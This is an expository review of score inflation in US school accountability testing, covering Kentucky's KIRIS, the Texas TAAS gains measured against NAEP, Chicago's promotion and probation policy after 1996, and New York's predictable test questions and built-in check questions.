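KIRIS scores kept rising in 1997, with gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, as White (1997) reported in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*. In 1999, supporters of the reforms finally had outside evidence. Kentucky's fourth-graders had done better in reading on the 1998 NAEP than in either 1992 or 1994, and Colorado and Connecticut were the only other states where this was true, according to Education Week.

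Critics noticed that Kentucky had also excluded more pupils with disabilities from the NAEP sample. The state's average rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a gain of 5.9 points with a standard error of 2.1. Wise calculated that the share of pupils excluded grew from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent over the same period. The additional excluded pupils would have had to score more than 110 points below the state average to cancel the whole gain, but scores about 35 points below it would have been enough to put the gain's statistical significance in doubt.

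Lauress Wise, who did research for the state, used individual pupils' KIRIS results to estimate how the excluded children would have done on NAEP. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports Wise's conclusion that the exclusions had a modest effect and that the gain was "clearly significant" even in the worst case. Richard Innes, an airline pilot and persistent critic of the state's education policies, objected that most of these pupils had received help on KIRIS that NAEP did not allow, such as having the questions read to them, which is a serious objection for a reading test. Wise replied that the study used the state scores as they stood and was meant only to translate them to NAEP's scale.

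The improvement in reading was probably real, though its size is uncertain. It came after 1994, so it cannot justify the earlier jump on KIRIS. The Hoover account calls it the only bright spot in the state's NAEP results. Kentucky improved slightly in most other categories, but less than other states did.

### The Texas miracle

Texas used a more conventional test than Kentucky, and its reported gains were better known. The state introduced the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) in 1990. From 1994 it tested reading and mathematics every year in grades 3 to 8 and in grade 10, mostly with multiple-choice questions. Pupils had to pass the tenth-grade tests to graduate, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and, in some cases, their pay.

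Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions after each round and wrote new ones for the next year, but these closely resembled the old ones in format and content.

Pass rates in Texas rose sharply. About 58 per cent of the pupils who started ninth grade in 1994 had passed the eighth-grade mathematics test, compared with 91 per cent of those who started in 2000, according to *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016). Black and Hispanic pupils gained the most, and the state's education commissioner said that Texas was closing the gap between minority and majority children. People called this the "Texas miracle", and the Texas system later became a template for the No Child Left Behind Act.

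Part of the rise in pass rates may have come from easier tests. Deming and colleagues cite Sandra Stotsky, who found that the content of TAAS became progressively easier between 1995 and 1998. The tenth-grade mathematics exam was at roughly an eighth-grade level by national standards, and pupils who passed it often struggled with the state's separate algebra exam.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared TAAS gains with NAEP gains in standard deviations (SD) rather than pass rates. In fourth-grade reading, where they could use the same years for both tests, TAAS scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 SD from 1994 to 1998, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP, white pupils gained 0.13 SD and minority pupils 0.15.

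White pupils made the smallest TAAS gain, 0.31 SD, so about two fifths of it carried over to NAEP, compared with closer to a third for the group with the largest TAAS gain. Not much of even this part can be credited to Texas, because fourth-graders across the country also improved. White pupils in Texas gained only 0.08 SD more than white pupils nationally, and minority pupils gained no more than their counterparts elsewhere.

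Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception. NAEP scores rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 SD, far more than in the nation as a whole, so there was some real improvement. White pupils in Texas pulled furthest ahead of the national trend. TAAS scores rose considerably more than NAEP scores, but this comparison is less exact because NAEP did not test mathematics in the same years as reading. Klein and colleagues had to compare NAEP gains from 1992 to 1996 with TAAS gains from 1994 to 1998. These periods share only two years, and half of the NAEP gain could have come before Texas had fully introduced its test. The eighth-grade mathematics comparison has the same weakness. There, the NAEP gain was only slightly above the national one, while the TAAS gain was very large.

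To see whether Texas pupils learned more as they moved through school, Klein and colleagues also compared fourth-graders on NAEP with eighth-graders four years later. The samples contained different children from the same cohort. In mathematics, white eighth-graders in Texas scored 56 points higher in 1996 than white fourth-graders there had in 1992, compared with a difference of 54 points nationally. Black pupils advanced by 50 points both in Texas and nationally, and Hispanic pupils by 47 in Texas and 49 nationally. In reading, every group in Texas advanced by one point less than the same group nationally.

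These results do not mean that Texas had poor schools. A study by David Grissmer and colleagues, also published by RAND in 2000, found that Texas tended to score higher on NAEP than other states once the researchers adjusted for population differences. A state can have high achievement and still overstate how fast it is rising.

The Texas Education Agency ran its own check in 1999 by giving a sample of pupils the Metropolitan Achievement Test, a national commercial test. They scored slightly above the national norm in most subjects. But each school chose which classes and pupils took part, and the agency did not publish the pupils' TAAS scores. Without those scores, nobody could tell whether the schools had picked their better pupils, or compare results on the two tests.

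### Two accounts of the gap between white and black pupils

The results of the two tests differed most in the gaps between racial and ethnic groups. On NAEP, white fourth-graders in Texas outscored black fourth-graders in reading by a full standard deviation in 1998, slightly more than in 1994. On TAAS, the gap started somewhat smaller and shrank substantially, so that by 1998 it was about half as wide as on NAEP. The gap between white and Hispanic pupils also widened slightly on NAEP and narrowed on TAAS.

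Klein and colleagues thought a plausible reason was that schools with many poor and minority pupils prepared more heavily for the test. Other research had found that Texas teachers in low-performing schools reported preparing more heavily than teachers elsewhere. If so, the pupils the policy was meant to help had the least trustworthy scores. The 1990 retest had found almost no relationship between inflation and a school's share of minority pupils, so researchers could not take this pattern for granted.

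TAAS may also have been too easy for some pupils. If a child already answers nearly every question correctly, their score can barely rise, so other children's scores catch up even if they are no closer in ability. This could explain part of the narrowing. It would also have held down the total gain on TAAS, which makes the difference between the TAAS and NAEP gains harder to explain.

Even the modest NAEP gains in Texas may have overstated pupils' progress. Klein and colleagues cite work by Walter Haney, a critic of the Texas system, showing that the state excluded a growing share of pupils with disabilities from NAEP while the national share fell. More pupils were also dropping out or repeating a year. Holding weak pupils back can raise the average in every grade, because the children in each grade are older and the weakest have not yet reached it.

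Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail, so some of the disagreement could reflect what Texas chose to teach. They doubted that this was enough to explain the disagreement, asking how much reading and mathematics could differ between Texas and the rest of the country.

### Twenty schools and three outside tests

The RAND researchers had become interested in Texas because of an odd result in another project. In spring 1997, about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 schools took TAAS in reading and mathematics. A few weeks later, the researchers gave the same children three more tests: a multiple-choice science test, a mathematics test with written answers, and a science test in which pupils carried out experiments and recorded the results.

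They then calculated correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and show how closely two sets of scores go together. They did this first for individual pupils and then for school averages. Correlations between school averages are normally higher, because pupils' lucky guesses and bad days largely cancel out across a school.

| Scores compared | Across pupils | Across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests with one another | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
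| TAAS with outside tests | 0.42 to 0.53 | −0.07 to 0.21 |
| TAAS mathematics with TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Outside tests with subsidised school lunches | −0.10 to −0.18 | −0.66 to −0.76 |
| TAAS mathematics with subsidised school lunches | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| TAAS reading with subsidised school lunches | −0.14 | −0.21 |

As expected, schools that did well on one outside test did well on the others, and schools with more children on subsidised lunches, a rough measure of poverty, did worse on all three. TAAS scores correlated moderately with outside test scores for individual pupils, but there was almost no correlation for schools. A parent could learn something from a child's TAAS score, but an official who ranked these 20 schools by average TAAS score would have learned almost nothing about how they ranked on the other tests.

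Different subject matter cannot account for this. School averages on the two outside science tests correlated strongly with those on the outside mathematics test, but averages on TAAS mathematics had a correlation of only 0.02 with that same test. Uneven test preparation could produce this pattern. If some schools raise all their pupils' scores by drilling and others do not, the order of pupils within each school stays roughly the same while the order of the schools changes. The poorest and richest schools both had higher TAAS mathematics averages than those in between, which would fit unusually heavy preparation in the poorest.

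Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from these schools. All 20 were in one part of Texas, and the researchers had not chosen them to represent even that region. With so few schools, a correlation near zero would have been compatible with a true correlation of about 0.4 even if the sample had been random, though not with the 0.7 or more found among the outside tests. The study was a good reason to test more schools, and the researchers recommended regular audit testing. The statewide comparison with NAEP is stronger evidence of inflation.

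### The questions behind the gap

A gap between two tests may arise because pupils improved on some skills but not others. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, looked for evidence of this in the results for individual questions on TAAS and NAEP.

Texas was not unusual in having a gap. Jacob found considerable inflation in several states, including some with very different testing systems. Reardon and colleagues put the average gap in Jacob's study, across four states in the 1990s, at 0.08 SD per two years. The fourth-grade reading figures for Texas give 0.09 SD per two years for white pupils, and more for black and Hispanic pupils.

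Some obvious differences between the tests only partly explained the faster rise on TAAS. NAEP includes questions with written answers, for example, and lets pupils use calculators, rulers or other aids on many of its multiple-choice questions. Jacob found that differences in skills and question formats explained the fourth-graders' disproportionate gain but not the eighth-graders'.

Under this kind of explanation, fourth-grade pupils improved most on elements that had more weight on TAAS than on NAEP. They had learned something where those elements were real skills, but the gain is harder to defend where they were question formats, so the explanation does not make the scores valid.

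The eighth-grade result is more troubling. Something raised TAAS scores beyond what the measured differences in skill and format could explain. Possible explanations include coaching on finer details, cheating, and changes in which pupils took each test. Anyone who argues that state tests and NAEP simply measure different things has to explain why the measured differences account for so little of the eighth-grade gap.

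### College and earnings

Even an inflated score gain may come with teaching that helps pupils later, and a second test might not detect that benefit. Deming and colleagues therefore followed nearly 890,000 pupils who entered Texas public high schools between 1995 and 1999 and linked their school records to data on college and earnings in the state.

Texas rated each high school by its lowest pass rate in any subject for any large enough group of pupils. In over 90 per cent of cases, this was a pass rate in mathematics. To avoid the label "Low-Performing", a school needed at least 25 per cent of each group to pass in 1995. This minimum rose by five percentage points a year, to 50 per cent in 2000. A school with an expected pass rate of 35 per cent was safe in 1995, had an even chance of failing in 1997 and was almost certain to fail in 1998, even if its pupils had not changed. The researchers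 used these rules to compare pupils from years when their school was at risk with pupils from years when the same school was safe, allowing for their backgrounds and eighth-grade scores.

Pressure to avoid the lowest rating helped pupils, and the benefits went almost entirely to those who had failed an eighth-grade exam. Among these pupils:

| Outcome | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School close to "Recognized" |
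|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time | +4.7 percentage points | no clear effect |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 percentage points | −1.8 percentage points |
| Completed a bachelor's degree | +1.3 percentage points | −0.7 percentage points |
| Annual earnings at age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

The gains in the first column are small in absolute terms, but only about 10 per cent of such pupils attended a four-year college and about 5 per cent completed a degree. Mathematics courses seem to have been important. Pupils in schools at risk went further in mathematics, including courses beyond the level of the tenth-grade exam, and drilling for the exam alone would not have put more of them into advanced algebra. Once the researchers allowed for this extra coursework, the effects on degrees and earnings nearly vanished.

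A further check supports the view that the ratings caused these effects. The estimated effects were close to zero in schools where a weak group would have put the rating at risk had it been large enough to count.

The second column of the table covers schools that were trying to reach "Recognized", the second-highest rating, which required a pass rate of between 70 and 80 per cent depending on the year. Low-scoring pupils in these schools were worse off as adults, probably because schools reclassified some of them as special education pupils, who did not count towards the rating and did not have to pass the exam to graduate. They were 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education after eighth grade, an increase that more than doubled the usual rate of about 2 per cent, and they completed less mathematics. The estimated harm disappeared when Deming and colleagues allowed for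 special education status, which suggests but does not prove that reclassification was the main cause.

At a typical school at risk of the lowest rating, nearly half the pupils had failed eighth-grade mathematics. That was too many to exempt, so the school had to teach them. A typical school close to "Recognized" was about half the size and had far fewer failing pupils, so moving a handful into an exempt category could change its rating.

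Deming and colleagues compared pupils under more and less pressure within the same system, so they could not say whether the system made Texas as a whole better off. Their results also do not show that the TAAS gains missing from NAEP were real. A school can teach its weakest pupils both more mathematics and the habits of a particular test, and both would raise TAAS scores. In the schools close to "Recognized", pressure had no clear effect on the mathematics scores of low-scoring pupils, so anyone who judged the policy by those scores would have missed the harm.

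## Chicago after 1996: what teachers and pupils changed

Chicago's records show more about what teachers and pupils did than a comparison between a state test and NAEP, which can reveal a gap in scores but not much about how they produced it. The records track each pupil's scores, grade and special education status from year to year, and researchers also had the results for individual test questions.

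### Promotion and probation

Chicago was the first large American city to attach serious consequences for both pupils and schools to test scores. From 1996–97, pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial multiple-choice test, to move up a grade. The minimum was roughly the 20th percentile nationally. Pupils who missed it went to summer school for six weeks and retook the test. Those who failed again repeated the grade, except for 15-year-olds, who went to separate "transition centers". Eighth-graders had faced the rule a year earlier, and Allensworth (2004) reports in *Ending Social Promotion* that about 1,800 of them missed entry to ninth grade that year.

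In May 1997 nearly half of the third-graders covered by the rule failed, as did about a third of the sixth- and eighth-graders. Roughly two thirds of those who failed passed in August. About 20 per cent of third-graders and 10 to 15 per cent of the older pupils still had to repeat a grade. Before the policy, the rate had been 1 to 2 per cent, according to the National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011).

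Schools went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached national norms in reading on the same test. In the first year, 71 elementary schools, which together had more than 45,000 pupils, went on probation. If a school on probation did not improve, the district could dismiss or reassign its teachers and principal. The district did not use this power against elementary schools for several years, but by 1997 their staff reported being extremely worried about their jobs.

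### Estimating the effect on Iowa scores

Scores might have risen after 1996 for reasons other than the policy. The economy was growing, middle-class families might have been returning to the city, and earlier reforms might have started to work. Brian Jacob, the economist who also analysed individual questions on the Texas test, tried to separate the policy's effect from the effects of these other influences.

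Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used data from 1993 to 1996 to estimate how a pupil's score depended on family background, neighbourhood, school and earlier scores, and how scores were drifting over time. Jacob then projected these relationships forward to predict later scores if nothing had changed, and took the gap between actual and predicted scores as the estimated effect of the policy. The earlier scores came from three years before each test, because more recent ones might already reflect the policy. Jacob also left out pupils who were repeating a grade, because their growing numbers would have changed the mix of pupils being compared.

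By 2000, pupils scored about 0.3 SD above the prediction in mathematics and 0.2 SD above in reading. A regional trend could have caused these gains, so the second step compared Chicago with Cincinnati, Gary, Indianapolis, Milwaukee and St. Louis, none of which had a similar policy. Chicago's scores moved closely with theirs until 1996, then rose sharply while theirs stayed about level. This comparison put the effect at roughly 0.35 SD in mathematics and 0.25 SD in reading.

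The gains were also largest where the pressure was greatest. In sixth-grade mathematics, pupils in schools where fewer than 20 per cent of pupils met national norms gained 0.16 SD more than similar pupils in schools where over 40 per cent did. Extra help for schools on probation does not seem to explain this. Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared schools just above and just below the probation cutoff and found that the extra money and monitoring made no difference to scores.

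It is harder to tell whether the threat to schools or the threat to pupils did more to raise scores. In 1997, grades 4, 5 and 7 improved about as much as grades 3, 6 and 8, which had a promotion rule. This suggests that the pressure on schools raised scores. But interviews suggest that some children in grades 4, 5 and 7 thought the rule applied to them, perhaps because their teachers used it to motivate them. By 1998 the average mathematics gain in grades 3, 6 and 8 was about twice the gain in fifth grade, so the promotion rule probably mattered as well.

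Some of the estimated gain came from differences between versions of the test. Chicago used the same version in 1994, 1996 and 1998. When Jacob limited his analysis to those years, the eighth-grade gain in 1998 shrank from 0.31 to 0.22 SD in mathematics and from 0.20 to 0.14 SD in reading. These are still large effects for a school policy, but teachers who remembered the questions from earlier years could have prepared pupils for them.

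### The state test

Chicago's pupils also took a state test, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program, whose scores did not count toward promotion or probation. Like the Iowa test, it was timed and multiple-choice. Jacob used it as an audit test, comparing Chicago with other poor urban districts in Illinois up to 1998, after which the state replaced the test. The result depends heavily on what the comparison controls for.

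| Adjustments to the comparison | Estimated effect on state test scores, across three grades and two subjects |
|---|---|
| None | +0.23 to +0.31 |
| Pupils, schools and district resources | +0.05 to +0.18 |
| The same, plus each district's trend from 1993 to 1996 | −0.18 to +0.02 |

These figures are in standard deviations of school averages, so they are not directly comparable with the Iowa gains, which are in standard deviations of pupils' scores. But they show that Chicago was catching up with the other districts on the state test, as it had been before the policy began, with no extra jump in 1997 like the one on the Iowa test.

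This looks like score inflation, but the state test was a poor audit test. Until 1996 it arguably mattered more in Chicago than the Iowa test. Newspapers ranked schools by it every year, and from 1995 the state used it to put weak schools on a watch list. Some of the early rise in state scores may have come from preparing for the test. If teachers then switched their attention to the Iowa test, state scores could have fallen short of their earlier trend even if pupils were learning more. Pupils may also have put less effort into the state test once they knew that the Iowa test decided their future.

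In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob gave a more guarded reading of the same results. Chicago improved by roughly the same amount on the Iowa test and the state test over the decade, which would suggest general gains. But relative to earlier trends, only the Iowa scores responded to the policy, which would suggest inflation. Jacob thought the data did not necessarily support either conclusion. The tests differed in content, and Illinois did not release results for individual questions, so nobody could work out how Chicago's pupils would have done on a state test with the Iowa test's mix of topics.

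### What changed between the 2002 and 2005 versions

The summary of the 2002 working paper says without qualification that gains on the Iowa test "did not lead to comparable gains" on the state test. *Accountability, incentives and behavior* (Jacob, 2005), the journal version, limits this finding to younger pupils.

According to the National Research Council, eighth-graders had gained about 0.2 SD on the state test in both subjects two years into the policy, while the effect for third- and sixth-graders was negative or too small to distinguish from zero. In mathematics, where the journal version allows a direct comparison of the two tests, the average effect across the three grades was 0.11 SD on the Iowa test and 0.04 SD on the state test. So on average, a little over a third of the gain carried over to the state test, but that average combines a significant rise in one grade with a significant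 fall in another.

The working paper hinted at the eighth-grade result. In its analysis of Chicago schools alone, eighth-grade reading on the state test was 0.19 SD above its earlier trend. The main analysis treated 1997 as the first year of the policy in every grade, although eighth-graders had faced the promotion rule in 1996. Counting 1996 as a year before the policy would make an effect on them harder to see. Eighth-graders had the strongest reason to work, since those who failed could not go on to high school with their friends. The later version suggests that some of their improvement was general.

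### Which questions pupils got right

Chicago gave the same version of the Iowa test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so Jacob could compare pupils' answers to identical questions. After he adjusted for each question's difficulty and position, the share of correct answers in mathematics rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills (computation and number concepts such as place value), but by only 1.7 points on estimation, data interpretation and word problems. Pupils improved most on calculations with fractions, by nearly 5.7 points. They made little or no progress on multi-step word problems or on reading relationships from charts and tables.

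Computation and number concepts make up a large part of the Iowa test and are comparatively easy to teach. The state test had fewer straightforward calculations and usually put them inside word problems. The data are consistent with reallocation within math toward the skills on the Iowa test, which would explain at least part of the difference in results between the two tests. Survey evidence also suggests that teachers did more to prepare pupils for the Iowa test after 1996.

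The weakest schools did more than drill arithmetic, however. Education Next gives results for schools divided into three equal groups by their earlier reading scores. All three groups improved more in computation and number concepts than in other areas, but the lowest-achieving schools also improved in problem-solving and data analysis, while the highest-achieving schools made little or no progress there.

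In reading, by contrast, pupils improved by about the same amount on questions about facts, inferences and the author's purpose, so there was no sign that teachers had concentrated on one kind of question. But the share of correct answers rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth of the test and by 6.7 points in the last fifth. Jacob attributes the difference to stamina, with pupils who used to give up or fill in answers at random now concentrating to the end. Faster readers would also do better on the last questions, so some of the difference could be real improvement in reading. There was no such difference in mathematics, probably because the mathematics test came in several short sections.

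More guessing accounts for little of the gain. In 1994 only 58 per cent of eighth-graders answered every mathematics question, even though the Iowa test had no penalty for wrong answers. By 1998 nearly 63 per cent did. If pupils had only been guessing more, the share of their answers that were correct would have stayed the same or fallen, but it rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. Even if every additional answer was a random guess, guessing would explain at most 10 to 15 per cent of the gain.

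These results led Jacob to object to how testing experts talk about inflation. Koretz had written that better performance on the tested material is "of no interest" unless it shows greater mastery of the domain. In Education Next, Jacob asked whether it was of no interest that children had become better at adding fractions. He proposed judging gains by whether they come from greater understanding of something educationally important, even if they do not carry over to another test. By that standard, gains from learning to add fractions count, but gains from extra concentration on test day probably do not. But parents and officials who saw the overall mathematics score rise by 0.3 SD still could not tell that word problems had improved much less.

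### Pupils whose scores did not count

Chicago's schools could also raise their results by changing whose scores counted. Pupils in some special education programmes did not take the Iowa test, and others took it but their scores were not reported. Neither group affected a school's probation status or was subject to the promotion rule.

Jacob estimates that by 1998 the policy had increased the share of pupils in special education by 14 to 24 per cent, depending on the grade. The increase was concentrated in low-achieving schools. Among sixth-graders whose earlier scores put them in the bottom quarter nationally, special education placements rose by about half in the lowest-achieving schools and by about a third in the middle group. They did not rise in the highest-achieving schools, which were at little risk of probation.

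Excluding bilingual pupils, for whom the rules changed in 1997, the share of pupils who took the test stayed at about 96 per cent after the policy began. The share whose scores counted fell from 86.6 to 83.9 per cent, which was too small a change to produce the gains. When Jacob added the unreported scores, the estimated eighth-grade effect in mathematics barely changed. It was just as large when he gave every untested pupil a score at the 10th percentile of their year group in their school.

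Jacob's records end in 2000, too early to show what became of the reclassified pupils in Chicago. In Texas, Deming and colleagues linked similar reclassification to lower earnings in adulthood.

### Repeating a grade and neglecting science

Schools also began to hold children back before they reached a grade with a promotion rule, which gave them an extra year to prepare. Between the mid-1990s and 1997, the share of pupils repeating a grade rose by a third in first grade and doubled in second grade. In grades 4, 5 and 7, the share rose from a little over 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. Outside first grade, these rates mostly peaked in 1997 and then fell, perhaps because teachers were reluctant to hold the same child back twice.

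In a study of about 148,000 third- and sixth-graders' records from 1997 to 1999, Jacob and a colleague found that repeating a grade may have raised the achievement of weak third-graders (Harvard Gazette, 2004). Critics worried more about later effects, since other studies had associated repeating a grade with dropping out. That association is weak evidence of harm, because the difficulties that lead a school to hold a child back may also lead the child to drop out.

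Science and social studies did not count towards promotion or probation. Jacob compared fourth- and eighth-graders' scores shortly before and after the policy began:

| Subject on the Iowa test | Counted under the policy | Gain, SD |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.23 |
| Reading | Yes | 0.17 |
| Science | No | 0.08 |
| Social studies | No | 0.05 |

Jacob read this as a shift of effort away from the subjects that did not count, as economic models of workers with several tasks predict. The National Research Council saw no evidence of a trade-off, because scores in science and social studies went up too. Both readings are possible, because the comparison used only one group of pupils from before the policy and one from after it in each grade, so it cannot show whether science would have improved faster without the policy. Low-achieving pupils made smaller gains than their classmates in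 science and social studies, but not in mathematics and reading. This is consistent with schools taking time from other subjects to help their weakest pupils pass.

### Attention to pupils near the cut score

For a school on probation, a pupil's reading score counted only as above or below the national 50th percentile. The school benefited if a child moved from the 45th percentile to the 55th, but not if a child moved from the 5th to the 25th. The promotion rule had a lower cutoff, but a child far below it was still unlikely to pass. Teachers with limited time therefore had a reason to spend it on pupils just below either cutoff.

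In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) examined test scores in Chicago after the 1996 reforms and again after No Child Left Behind arrived in 2002. Both times, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the lowest achievers. The requirements were harder in some grades and years than in others, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near the passing score that applied to them. The researchers inferred this from scores and did not observe the teaching.

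Jacob found a weaker version of the same pattern. Pupils who had previously scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates below or above that range. But these differences were considerably smaller than those between low- and high-achieving schools, which suggests that schools mostly changed what they did for everyone. According to the National Research Council's summary of the journal version, both lower and higher achievers gained in mathematics, with some indication of a decline in the lowest tenth.

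Studies of other places have not always found that schools neglected their lowest and highest achievers. The National Research Council describes research on North Carolina, where schools faced two sets of sanctions. The state's system judged schools by their pupils' gains, and schools threatened with state sanctions improved the scores of both lower and higher achievers. Schools facing sanctions under No Child Left Behind, which counted pupils above a proficiency mark, raised the scores of lower achievers only. A national study of that law also found fourth-grade mathematics gains among both groups. These results conflict with Chicago's less than they seem to, because a study that compares the lower half of pupils with the upper half can easily miss harm to the lowest tenth.

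When teachers concentrate on pupils near a cut score, the percentage of pupils above it can rise quickly while those furthest behind learn nothing more. This is another reason to distrust that percentage. The extra attention does not make the scores of the pupils near the cut score wrong, since they may have learned a great deal.

### Cheating in the classroom

Some teachers changed pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt described a way to detect this from test records. They looked for classes whose scores jumped in one year and then fell back or hardly grew the next, since changing answers raises a pupil's score without teaching the pupil anything. They also looked for unlikely answers, such as the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets, or children who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign can occur by chance or through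 good teaching, so they relied on classes that showed both. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. This is a minimum because the method would probably have missed a teacher who altered only a few answers. It would also miss generous marking of written answers, such as New York teachers gave to pupils just below the pass line on the state's Regents exams.

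Cheating became considerably more common after the 1996 policy, but Jacob reports that the increase could explain only an extremely small part of the rise in scores. If cheating had spread to another 2% of classrooms and raised scores there by one standard deviation (SD), the city's average would have risen by 0.02 SD. The actual gains were at least ten times as large.

Cheating can be much more widespread than this. In Atlanta, a state investigation in 2011 found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools it examined, and in 2015 a jury convicted 11 former educators of racketeering.

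## New York: predictable questions, built-in check questions and marks near the pass line

Chicago sometimes reused a version of its test, but New York State wrote mostly new questions each year. New questions offer little protection against score inflation if teachers can guess what they will look like. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) report in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* that New York's average eighth-grade mathematics score on the state test rose nearly seven times as much in the first three years of the testing programme as its NAEP score did over the four years spanning that period.

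### How a test becomes predictable

Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013) examined the tests of New York and Massachusetts for opportunities to inflate scores, in *The roots of score inflation*. They treated test writing as a series of choices, each of which narrows what pupils have to know. In the version of this framework that Koretz and colleagues later used, the narrowing has four stages:

1. The state decides which parts of the subject go into its standards, the official statements of what pupils should learn in each grade.
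2. The test writers decide which standards to test, how often, and for how many marks.
3. The wording of a standard rules some skills in and others out.
4. The questions cover only part of what the wording allows, and present it in particular ways.

Every test narrows its subject like this, but teachers can exploit the choices only if they recur from year to year.

The repeated features can be very small. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, give the example of a test writer who always draws straight-line graphs that slope upwards and cross the vertical axis above zero. Pupils could do well on those questions without being able to read any other kind of line. In another test, coordinate geometry carried much more weight than the state's standards justified because the writers kept using it as a setting for algebra questions.

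Education Week printed an example of how similar the questions can be from one year to the next. The 2007 question gave a town's population as three thousand nine hundred eight and asked for the number in digits. The 2008 question did the same with one thousand eight hundred four library books.

| Option | 2007 | 2008 | How the option treats the zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 398 | 184 | Leaves it out |
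| B | 3,098 | 1,084 | Puts it in the hundreds place |
| C | 3,908 | 1,804 | Puts it in the tens place (correct) |
| D | 3,980 | 1,840 | Puts it in the ones place |

Both numbers have four digits and a zero in the tens place, the wrong options follow the same pattern, and the correct answer has the same letter. Pupils still had to choose correctly in 2008, but a class that had practised on the 2007 paper could have learned where the zero goes in this one kind of number and still been unable to write "five thousand twenty" in digits.

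Some of this repetition is deliberate. Koretz and Béguin describe work at the Educational Testing Service, a large American test publisher, on templates that generate near-copies of a question, so that one version can replace another without changing a test's difficulty. Researchers there also compared ways of varying mathematics questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. Near-copies, which shared both content and style with another question, were generally easier for candidates than questions that shared only the mathematics, so familiar presentation itself raised scores.

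### Results on frequently tested standards

Jennings and Bearak looked for signs that teachers had noticed these patterns in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014), which analysed results for individual questions on three states' mathematics and English tests. The tests predictably emphasised some standards and consistently left others out, and a few standards typically accounted for a substantial share of the marks. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger part of the test in earlier years, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on them.

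The work was part of *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions*, a five-year project that collected question-level data from New York, Texas and Massachusetts. The Institute of Education Sciences, a federal agency, funded the project with about $1.6 million.

This pattern could also arise without test preparation, if test writers favour the standards that teachers already consider most important. Changes over time are more informative, and Koretz and colleagues cite two studies of them. Shen found that schools improved more on "teachable" questions than on others, especially in disadvantaged schools. Jennings, Bearak and Koretz found that gaps between racial groups on New York's mathematics tests had narrowed mainly because black and Hispanic pupils improved on the predictably tested standards. That would also help explain why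 a gap closed on the state test in Texas but stayed open on NAEP.

### New York raises its cut scores

In 2009, 86 per cent of New York's pupils in grades 3 to 8 counted as proficient in mathematics and 77 per cent in English. The education commissioner and the head of the Board of Regents, which oversees education in the state, said publicly that results on the state tests were misleading. In July 2010 the state raised its cut scores, and the share of pupils who counted as proficient fell to 61 per cent in mathematics and 53 per cent in English.

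These falls do not measure score inflation, because the state had raised the pass mark and the pass rate would have dropped even if every earlier gain had been real. Teachers also still have an incentive to prepare pupils for the test, since they can use old papers to prepare them for a high mark as easily as for a low one.

Making the tests harder to predict addresses the cause more directly. According to Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards*, state officials asked the publisher, McGraw-Hill, to cover more of each subject and to vary the questions more from year to year. The 2010 mathematics test was already broader, but the English test was not. The state also agreed to support research on inflation, which let Koretz and colleagues try out a different kind of test.

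### Check questions inside the test

NAEP is of limited use as an audit test because it covers only three grades and is not given every year. Koretz and Béguin proposed putting the audit inside the high-stakes test. In their self-monitoring assessment, most questions are the usual kind, and a few are check questions, which test the same domain but avoid the patterns that teachers can prepare pupils for. The same pupils answer both kinds in one sitting, under the same conditions.

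Before writing check questions, designers have to decide what people should be able to conclude from the score. Koretz and Béguin criticise a panel that advised on using NAEP to confirm state gains under No Child Left Behind. The panel argued that differences in question format, among other things, could excuse a mismatch between NAEP and state test results. Koretz and Béguin reply that a state wants to know whether its pupils can do mathematics, and format is seldom part of that. If pupils' gains disappear when the format changes, that is a reason to doubt the gains.

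The designers then look for repetition across several years of past exam papers. Commercial preparation guides help, since they show which patterns teachers are likely to know. Omissions are harder to spot than repetitions because nothing in the papers points to them.

This search leads to two kinds of check question. A content check question covers important material that the test has usually left out, to detect reallocation. A style check question covers familiar material in an unfamiliar way, to detect coaching. For example, a check question might allow a calculator and use a triangle whose third side is not a whole number, to catch pupils who have memorised the 3:4:5 ratio instead of learning the Pythagorean theorem.

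A lower score on the check questions is not enough to show inflation, because those questions may simply be harder. The designers need to know how the two kinds compared before teachers began preparing pupils for the test. In simplified form, if *O* is the percentage of correct answers on ordinary questions and *A* the percentage on check questions, with 1 for the first year and 2 for a later one:

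estimated inflation = (*O₂* − *O₁*) − (*A₂* − *A₁*)

Suppose pupils start with 60 per cent on the ordinary questions and 50 per cent on the check questions, and three years later score 75 and 55. They have gained 15 points on the ordinary questions and 5 on the check questions, so the estimated inflation is 10 points. The gap between the two scores is now 20 points, but 10 of those were there at the start.

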